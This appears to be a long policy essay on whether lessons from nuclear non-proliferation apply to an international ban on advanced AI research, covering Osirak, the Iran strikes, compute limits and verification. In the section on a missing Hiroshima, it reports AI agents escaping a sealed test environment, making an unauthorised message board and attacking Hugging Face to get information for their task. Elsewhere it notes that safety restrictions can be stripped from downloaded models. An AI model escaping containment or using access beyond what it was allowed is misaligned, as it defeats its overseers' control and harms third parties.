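A civil nuclear industry might make a bomb less likely if dependence on trade restrains governments, even though it trains people and builds plants that a weapons programme could use. Miller compared the dates of countries' energy and weapons programmes. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, began building or inherited power reactors without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. Several of them, including Finland, Japan and both German states, were in dangerous regions.

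Seventeen countries pursued the bomb after the first power reactor began supplying electricity in 1954. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point during that pursuit, but only five had started the energy programme first. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before its suspected weapons programme began, and scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Miller also found that countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to start pursuing nuclear weapons, or to succeed once they had started.

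Miller's explanation is partly about fuel. Most power reactors need specially made rods of enriched uranium. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve produced the rods, and all but one of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country caught working on a bomb could therefore lose the fuel for its power stations. A country with nuclear power would also be more likely to get caught, because its foreign contracts and visible reactors attract the attention of intelligence agencies. A government determined to build a bomb may do better without nuclear power stations, since most countries that built their own centrifuges did so unnoticed.

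That last point also weakens the evidence. If governments that want a bomb avoid the civil route because outsiders watch it, countries with power stations will seek weapons less often even if the power stations have no restraining effect. Other studies, which Miller cites, have found that countries with more nuclear cooperation agreements, or with foreign help in making bomb material, were more likely to seek weapons. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) suggests that the risk is greatest at middling levels of nuclear technology, because a country with very little cannot build a bomb and a country with a great deal has usually passed up many chances to do so.

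All these findings may be right. A country that sells another reactors and fuel gains influence over it, but can lose that influence by selling it an enrichment plant. The United States seems to have acted on this principle in the 1970s, when it tried to stop sales of enrichment and plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that in every case it at least partly blocked the sales or tightened their conditions.

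### The raid on Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. The raid is the attack people cite most often when they argue about whether bombing can stop a nuclear programme.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but Saddam Hussein was still interested in a bomb. Miller relies here on *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's reconstruction of what followed, based on Iraqi sources. Iraq turned to enriching uranium and acquired the technology largely without other countries noticing. By the 1991 Gulf War, it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

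The attack also seems to have left outsiders watching for a new reactor while Iraq worked on enrichment. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and judged that whether Iraq could have a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign country supplying it with a large reactor. Because Iraq belonged to the NPT, inspectors could have monitored a rebuilt Osirak, but they did not know about the workshops where Iraqi engineers were making enrichment equipment.

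Defenders of the raid reply that it still delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, ten years after the attack, and enrichment proved slow and difficult. Its centrifuge programme began only in 1987, and engineers were testing a machine based on an old Urenco design days before the allied bombing started in January 1991. If the reactor had survived and Iraq had diverted its plutonium, Saddam might have had a weapon when he invaded Kuwait.

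How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq could have done with the reactor. Diverting plutonium would have been difficult while inspectors and French technicians were watching, so the reactor Israel destroyed may not have been a fast route to a bomb. Iraq was also fighting an expensive war with Iran for most of the decade, which could explain part of the delay. The programme ended because a coalition went to war over Kuwait, not because anyone had discovered how far it had got. The raid probably did set Iraq back, but the programme that followed was more secret and might well have succeeded if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

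Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor better supports the case for such attacks, because Syria is not known to have replaced the reactor. A reactor is a single large building that takes years to construct, whereas centrifuges are small, and a country that has learned to make them can set up new ones elsewhere.

### What the bombing of Iran destroyed

Iran had thousands of centrifuges and the engineers to make more when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the twelve-day war, and the two countries bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel's targets at Isfahan included a plant for converting uranium from one chemical form to another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). President Trump called Iran's programme "obliterated".

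The damage was severe enough to stop known enrichment at these sites. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, saw no sign in October 2026 that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants. If that is right, Iran has lost well over a year of production because of the strikes. His observation is better evidence about large plants, which satellites can photograph, than about small ones.

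The fate of Iran's enriched uranium is unknown. Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began, and inspectors have not been able to verify any of it since. Grossi estimated that this would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA also does not know where about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium is, according to a confidential agency report of 13 November 2026 described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

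Iran may also have a plant that nobody outside the country has seen. On 12 June 2025, it told the IAEA about a new enrichment site at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats suspect that the site is in a network of tunnels, but its exact location and condition remain unconfirmed (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpiles*).

A hidden enrichment plant could be small. The kind Kemp described, which needs a year to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, could make the same amount in weeks from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent. Iran would still have to recover the uranium if it is under rubble, turn it into metal and build a working device. The loss of the conversion plant and the killing of nuclear scientists would slow that work. The strikes have probably increased the time Iran would need to build a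 usable weapon, but they have also made it harder for anyone else to tell how close it is.

### Inspectors shut out

Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear plants almost every day before June 2025, but Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks. That September, Grossi reached a deal in Cairo that allowed visits to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran, but not to the bombed ones. Iranian officials accuse Israel and the United States of using the agency's findings as a pretext, and both wars did follow critical IAEA reports.

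The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, made matters worse. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites also came under attack again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. Inspectors visited Bushehr that month but no other Iranian nuclear site. In November Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not return to the damaged plants until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands.

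Diplomacy came close to dealing with the uranium. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April and on 18 June signed a memorandum on ending the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently lifting them. The memorandum allowed 60 days for a final agreement, but that period ended on 17 August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's top security official has since repeated that the uranium will not leave the country.

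### Has the bombing made Iran want a bomb?

Iranian politicians now argue for nuclear weapons more openly than they did before the strikes. Khatiri (2026) lists several examples from October in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, written for the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group. A member of the parliamentary leadership suggested that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, might revise his late father's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. A hardline party said that the wars had proved Iran's need for a deterrent, and called for leaving the treaty. The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, has also called for withdrawal and for a review of defence doctrine, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*.

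Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's security committee, disagreed. He warned that leaving would suggest that Iran was moving towards a bomb and would help other countries unite against it.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in Doha on 5 December 2026 that Iran remained in the NPT, that it had not yet changed its nuclear doctrine, and that the religious ruling still stood. But he also said that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear programme and that Iranians were debating whether to change the doctrine (Infobae, *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país "existe un debate"*, 2026).

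This is evidence that the attacks have increased support for a bomb among Iranian politicians, but not that the leadership has decided to build one. However, a government that had secretly decided to build a bomb would have good reason to keep saying what Araghchi said. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent before the first strike, so the bombing cannot explain why it wanted to be close to a weapon. But the bombing has weakened the argument for staying just short of one. That position was supposed to give Iran some of the protection of a bomb without the penalties for having it, but Iran has now suffered two wars and the return of UN sanctions.

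On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to attack again once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. New strikes could hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan again, but nobody can say with confidence where Iran's enriched uranium is.

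## Does AI research share the features that made nuclear controls work?

Export controls, inspections and bombing all act on physical things, such as uranium, centrifuges and buildings. Researchers who want to control advanced AI have often looked to nuclear history for a model, and in 2025 Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons from it. Some cover the first years after the discovery of fission, while others cover rivalry between states, international bodies or safety rules within one country.

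Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require a close likeness. Some borrow strategic ideas, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea is that a state would not try to dominate AI if rivals could attack the computers it depended on. Others look for mistakes to avoid, such as offering a deal like the Baruch Plan that locks in one side's lead. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because anyone who suggests that an international body should own the world's most powerful computers can point out that American officials proposed something similar for uranium in 1946.

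These uses of the comparison still work despite large differences between the technologies, and sometimes the difference is itself the lesson. But a government that wants to copy nuclear safeguards does need AI to be like nuclear technology in the ways that made those safeguards work. The review is also better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether their conclusions are sound. Hatz included only studies that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so people who think the comparison is useless are probably under-represented.

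### Comparing the two technologies

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on an AI research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Easier for large projects, little help with small experiments |
| Visible plants | Reactors and large enrichment plants | Large data centres | Easier for large projects, little help with small experiments |
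| Copying the finished product | Each bomb needs new material | A trained system is a file | Harder |
| Developers | States | Mostly companies | Harder to pass, perhaps easier to enforce |
| Civilian value | Power, medicine and research | Uses in almost every industry | Harder |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad, but not on what to do about it | Disputed | Harder |
| Shared shock | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None yet | Uncertain |

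Developing a leading AI system takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argued that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, but they accepted that nobody can build an advanced AI model without chips, just as nobody can build a bomb without fissile material. They estimated that the United States and China together have more than two thirds of the world's compute.

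In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that AI has no input that governments can withhold from others as they can plutonium. They conceded that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single supplier, ASML. But they cited reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China, expected Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and noted that better algorithms can improve performance without better hardware.

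Their comparison makes nuclear material look easier to control than it was, since many countries learned to build centrifuges. By contrast, Scher counts only a handful of companies that can make cutting-edge chips, so it may be easier to stop a country from making them than from enriching uranium. But chips are harder to trace once they leave the factory, partly because they are not radioactive.

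Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power supply. Most researchers in Hatz's review who discuss inspection expect AI to be harder to check than nuclear material. One of them, Baker, thought the problem might be manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed inspection methods early enough.

Inspections can also expose secrets, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and inspections also offered chances to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

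Data-centre records could reveal how a company trains its models. Future chips might be able to prove how someone used them without revealing the details. Daley warns that better analysis of the records would catch more violations but also let a rival infer more about the work.

AI is harder to control because it can be copied. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian summary of a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs. Klyman and Piliero noted that anyone could download many models only one generation behind the best, and could cheaply remove their safety restrictions with a little extra training. Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contrasts the strict custody of nuclear weapons with AI companies' need to spread their products quickly and widely.

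A ban on owning advanced models would be much harder to enforce than a ban on owning bombs. South Africa could take apart its six bombs, but no government could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. This strengthens the case for acting earlier, at the research stage.

### Companies, customers and a missing Hiroshima

States built the first nuclear weapons, while companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero reported that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. The Foreign Affairs essay, which the news site Minval published in Russian, argues that commercial pressure makes companies move faster than governments can regulate them. Gibbons also objects that a few unelected company heads decide when to release powerful models. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but voters elect the president and Congress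 can remove the president from office.

Private development could also make a ban easier to enforce. Courts can punish a company, officials know where its offices are, and its employees can resign and speak to the press, as some AI researchers have. Employees of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons network, did not have that freedom. The greater danger is that a government forbids its companies to do the research but secretly continues it itself. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. A government that cannot restrain its own companies would also have little to offer a rival in a treaty.

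The civilian value of AI is probably the biggest political obstacle to a ban. Horowitz and Kahn observe in AI Frontiers that nuclear power provides less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, while AI has uses across the economy. A country that gave up the bomb could keep its nuclear power stations, so its citizens lost little that they used. Klyman and Piliero add that nothing technical separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. For example, a system that helps scientists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

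The line between peaceful and military nuclear work was less sharp than some accounts claim. Several countries have separated plutonium to make reactor fuel, although these accounts describe the process as having no peaceful purpose. Governments have also argued for two decades over whether Iran's enrichment was peaceful. Negotiators made the line usable by setting numerical limits, such as the 3.67 per cent limit on Iran's uranium enrichment.

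An AI treaty could also set a numerical limit, such as a cap on the compute used to train one model. A limit is harder to choose for research than for training, because a small experiment can lead to a large advance. Under Scher's scheme, companies would have to stop research aimed at more capable systems but could continue to offer existing ones, so people would keep the benefits they have now but lose any that the next generation might bring.

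People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position at once, while the strategic value of AI increases gradually with its performance. If they are right, a state that fell slightly behind in AI under a ban would have less to fear than one facing a rival's nuclear monopoly. They accept that superintelligence, which supporters of a ban most want to prevent, might be an exception.

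Several studies in Hatz's review contrast this disagreement with the world's united response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero likewise describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that AI has had no comparable event to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that advanced models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The essay describes the significance of these incidents as ambiguous and argues that they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight.

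War on the Rocks describes one such incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information they needed for their task.

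The nuclear record gives only limited support to the idea that a shock produces controls. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United Nations talks of 1946 failed within months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only 25 years after the bombing. Some researchers also showed restraint without a disaster, as American physicists did in 1940 and biologists did in 1974. A serious AI accident might bring governments together, or it might convince them that the technology is too powerful to leave to a rival.

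*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's CISAC, questions the comparison with a sudden attack and likens AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. It warns that the usual comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst dangers. If the harm from AI builds up gradually, there may never be one event that persuades everybody.

The Foreign Affairs essay is more convincing when it argues that people give nuclear institutions too much credit. It attributes much of the restraint to superpower pressure and the cost of weapons programmes, and the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. But it credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme, although Iraq responded to the Osirak raid by starting a more secret programme.

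### How much compute does a discovery take?

Limits on large data centres might not stop AI research, because many experiments are small. Scher explains that AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms, which are the methods for turning compute and data into a working system. If a treaty restricted only compute, researchers could still make progress by finding better algorithms or data.

Better algorithms can apparently make up for some, but not all, of the effect of chip controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek says training it took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Meta used 30.84 million hours, about eleven times as much, on better chips to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Its chief executive said the real problem was the ban on shipments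 of advanced chips, not money.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett estimated how much compute researchers needed to discover algorithmic advances used in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, including advances carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments.

According to Scher, about half of the advances needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, and about half needed less than about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight chips, each running at 400 trillion operations a second, would finish that many in less than four days.

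Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Even the small enrichment plant that Kemp described would take up more room and need a supply of uranium, whereas a secret AI laboratory would need only electricity and a few chips for this kind of work.

The estimate probably understates the compute needed for discovery, though. Barnett counted the experiments described in published papers, but a research group may abandon many ideas before it finds one worth publishing. Some papers also gave too little information to calculate how much compute their experiments used. Both models date from 2024, so researchers working on today's systems may need more compute, or may have found ways to experiment with less.

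A bigger objection is that researchers have to test their ideas at scale. Industry engineers report that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that two advances could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023, and that the benefits of both depended on scale. One was the switch from an older kind of network, which reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. The estimate relies partly on extrapolation.

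Researchers commonly write a model's capability as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *T* is the compute used to train it and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose a treaty holds *T* at 100 while secret research raises *A* from 10 to 1,000. Capability still rises a hundredfold, so the limit on compute has achieved little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while *A* is less than *T*. Capability would then rise only tenfold, because the gains stop when *A* reaches 100 until somebody gets more chips.

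If the second formula is closer to the truth, limits on chips would also limit what forbidden research could achieve. But the same paper offers another possible explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' finding. Companies may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they were getting more compute every year. If a treaty stopped that growth, researchers might look harder for methods that work well at small scale. Nobody knows how many such methods there are, and Scher adds that there is no public answer to how much a shortage of compute holds back leading research.

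### Fewer people to watch, and fewer to talk

Relatively few people can advance the most capable AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, but the number could be as low as a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. The occupiers of Germany and Japan kept registers of scientists, and a modern government could keep track of tens of thousands of people. But a secret project may need very few of them, as South Africa built its bombs with only a few hundred people.

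AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. They are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. But monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

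Automating AI research could remove insiders, who are one of the best sources of information about secret research. Insiders exposed hidden weapons work in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Taiwan, but a laboratory where AI systems wrote the code and ran the experiments would have fewer employees who might defect. Scher points out that most AI research now requires both human experts and compute, but that a secret project would need only compute once AI could do the research alone.

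### How could inspectors check?

Scher lists 28 methods for parties to an agreement to verify that the others are keeping it, and divides them into four groups by target. The list does not specify exactly which research a treaty would ban.

Eight methods are meant to uncover or prevent secret projects. Scher thinks the most effective would be ordinary intelligence work and whistleblowers, who could receive money and asylum for their families. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Short-notice inspections are another option. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any site in a member state, and the state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

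Another twelve methods apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as today's AI companies. An AI system could examine all their code and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. That would reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Daley describes. But outsiders would have to be sure that the review took place every time, that nobody could trick the AI system, and that the system was not undermining the check.

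Five methods check how people use chips that inspectors have already located. Under one, anyone who wanted to train a model on a large monitored cluster would have to submit the code, and reviewers would check it for new techniques. A secret laboratory might discover a technique on a few chips but would risk exposure if it used the technique on a monitored cluster. Bundy's proposed ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have worked similarly, because it allowed calculations but a test explosion would have exposed whoever set it off. The code review would not catch a violator who also had a large secret data centre.

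The remaining three methods aim to keep dangerous AI systems and knowledge from spreading, or to stop anyone from developing such systems. An agreement might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would be weak evidence that it lacks that ability. Restrictions on new models would also come too late to prevent the development of systems that already help with research.

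Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Some of the methods, such as interviews, would be easy to introduce. Others need much more development, especially checks on how people use chips. Governments could also misuse these methods to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research.

A ban might stop much of the research even if inspectors caught no one, because most people and companies obey the law. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10 per cent of its previous level as investors withdrew and researchers avoided prison and social stigma, but calls this figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, ten years of illegal research would achieve as much as one year at the old pace if effort fell to 10 per cent, or about five weeks if it fell to 1 per cent.

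In occupied Japan, fear of breaking the rule stopped more physics than enforcement did, so a large fall in AI research under a ban is plausible. Sweden is a less encouraging case, because its ministers wanted to keep the weapons option open and the research they permitted overlapped heavily with the research they had forbidden. A government that secretly wanted the results of AI research could protect its own laboratory in much the same way. With a large data centre and AI systems to do the work, that laboratory could make far more progress than its share of the remaining human effort would suggest.

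## Would a ban on advanced AI research restrain rivals or spur them?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay on 12 September 2026, and the heads of two other leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, quickly agreed, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Trump. The next day President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there.

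Other leaders called for restraint at the United Nations later that month, and Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026) reported that they clashed with Trump. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation required practical solutions.

Trump's objection applies most directly to an American ban that China does not join. If China also agreed to stop, the main danger would be secret cheating. A global treaty would also have to deal with countries that refused to sign.

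### The case for prohibition

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban any work that moves materially towards superintelligence. Nobody could train a new system with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

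The treaty would also forbid research into better ways of training general-purpose systems, training methods that could escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips or better ways of making them. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Each government would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for keeping researchers in permitted jobs, an international centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

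Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They still include restrictions because the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a project would need only 1/243 as much computing, and inspectors would have to find correspondingly smaller clusters. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

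There is a good reason for an AI treaty to go further than the NPT and restrict research. Better centrifuges made enrichment easier, but physicists never found a way to build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, so inspectors could monitor that material and leave nuclear research free. If AI research continued, it could eventually make a limit on large data centres useless.

Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. Countries that joined would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the ban who tried to build superintelligence. Advanced AI still depends on a few chip companies and on data centres that satellites can see, but Miotti says better algorithms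 and smaller hardware may soon make monitoring impossible.

Miotti argues that nuclear history shows hostile powers can cooperate. Sceptics once said that nuclear non-proliferation was impossible too, Miotti writes, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that doesn't show how far the weapons spread, and deterrence or luck may explain why they weren't used as well as any treaty does.

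In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a former British minister, argues that Britain should lead negotiations for a moratorium. Hunt points to a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. These are better precedents for destroying existing weapons under inspection than for stopping a technology before anyone has it. Hunt also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. This matches the Stag Hunt, a game in which each player is willing to cooperate if the others do, but it doesn't settle who would pause first.

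The company heads asked for slower development, which does not satisfy supporters of a ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that slowing down would not remove the threat of extinction. The article also reports bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States. Alex Sobel MP introduced the British bill on 8 September, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American one.

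### If the United States stopped alone

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a bill that would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* criticizes the bill as unilateral disarmament by a country already under cyberattack. It reports that Chinese hackers have used a freely available AI model to break into Taiwanese government websites. It argues that the bill would let other countries overtake American companies when Americans need the best tools to find and fix security weaknesses.

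Supporters of a treaty largely agree that a halt by one country alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Miotti says an American ban needs an accompanying international policy, starting with bilateral agreements.

The lead might last longer than six months, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and learns partly from the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so its progress slows.

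In a simplified version, the follower starts 60 points behind and advances 10 points a month, 8 by copying and 2 through its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But copying slows as the gap narrows. At 30 points behind, copying adds only 4 points a month, so the follower advances by 6, and near the end it has only its own 2 points a month. Catching up takes about twelve months, twice the original lead. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves and chips become more plentiful, also gives twelve months.

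The value of those twelve months depends on whether whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other side's AI. Gan's scenario makes very pessimistic assumptions, under which a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for twelve months to do safety research, and the first to finish can end that danger, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If the follower's system remains dangerous, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The percentages describe an imaginary case, but they suggest that a country's work to make its own AI safe may matter little if its rival's is unsafe.

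Some national rules could increase the global risk. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on the risk from the leading country's AI slows that country most towards the end, when both countries have very capable systems. This lowers the risk from the leader's AI but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is already racing to reach superintelligence, as people often assume when they object that a pause would favour China. They see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor public conduct suggesting that China is trying to get there first. They quote another researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story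 of such a race. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

The Allies raced against a German bomb project that had stalled, and this precedent makes Rendall and colleagues' warning plausible. But the warning is only a partial answer to the case against stopping alone, because a follower that carried on at its normal speed would still catch up with a leader that had stopped.

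Public statements are weak evidence of what a government intends. The Soviet Union sponsored the treaty against biological weapons while expanding its own programme. China's public statements about AI are also mixed. Rendall and colleagues cite a December 2025 article in Nature about China's plan to lead the world on AI regulation, but also an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

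### Have chip controls slowed China?

The United States has tried to preserve its lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. DeepSeek gives some evidence for both sides. Its chief executive complained about the shortage of advanced chips, but the company still trained a competitive model.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to make their own chips. Scher and colleagues say that China has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. American restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy the best foreign products, much as the loss of American fuel gave Argentina a reason to build an enrichment plant. But China might well have developed the industry anyway. The size of the effect in either direction is unknown, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

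Washington has not applied the export controls consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened them, for example by allowing Nvidia to send its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A study comparing Chinese progress before and after the first restrictions would have to account for these changes and for smuggling.

Gan's model suggests why even strict controls might gain only a little time. Gan assumes that a country needs four times as much research compute to double its speed at a given level of capability. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to only 13.3, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. On these assumptions, better security inside American laboratories would delay China more than a large cut in its computing power, though Gan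 does not estimate the cost or difficulty of either.

Governments can restrict access to AI models as well as chips. Persuasion reports that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and that the company had to disable both, so Americans lost access too.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China both stopped advanced AI research, neither would give up its position voluntarily, but each would still have to worry that the other was continuing in secret. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would make both countries the first members of its governing council and let each veto the decisions of its technical body.

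The council would also have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspected secret site, so the draft seems to let either government block an inspection of its own territory. Each government would still have its own intelligence services and would receive all the information the treaty's staff collected. Baruch spent much of 1946 fighting over a similar veto. His critics replied that no voting rule could force a great power to comply, and that a refusal would itself be a warning. The same reply applies here, though a warning helps only if it leaves time to respond.

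Gan's paper models how long the country that is behind would need to catch up if it cheated during a pause. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Their stock of chips, however, doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power and catches up faster. It would need 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

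Suppose inspectors always discover cheating within ten months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, but if the follower starts cheating a year later, it will already have overtaken the leader by the time the inspectors report it.

Iran also moved closer to a bomb after the United States left the 2015 agreement, but by then it was openly exceeding the agreed limits. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks even if everyone complies, so a pause can still become more fragile.

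### A worked example

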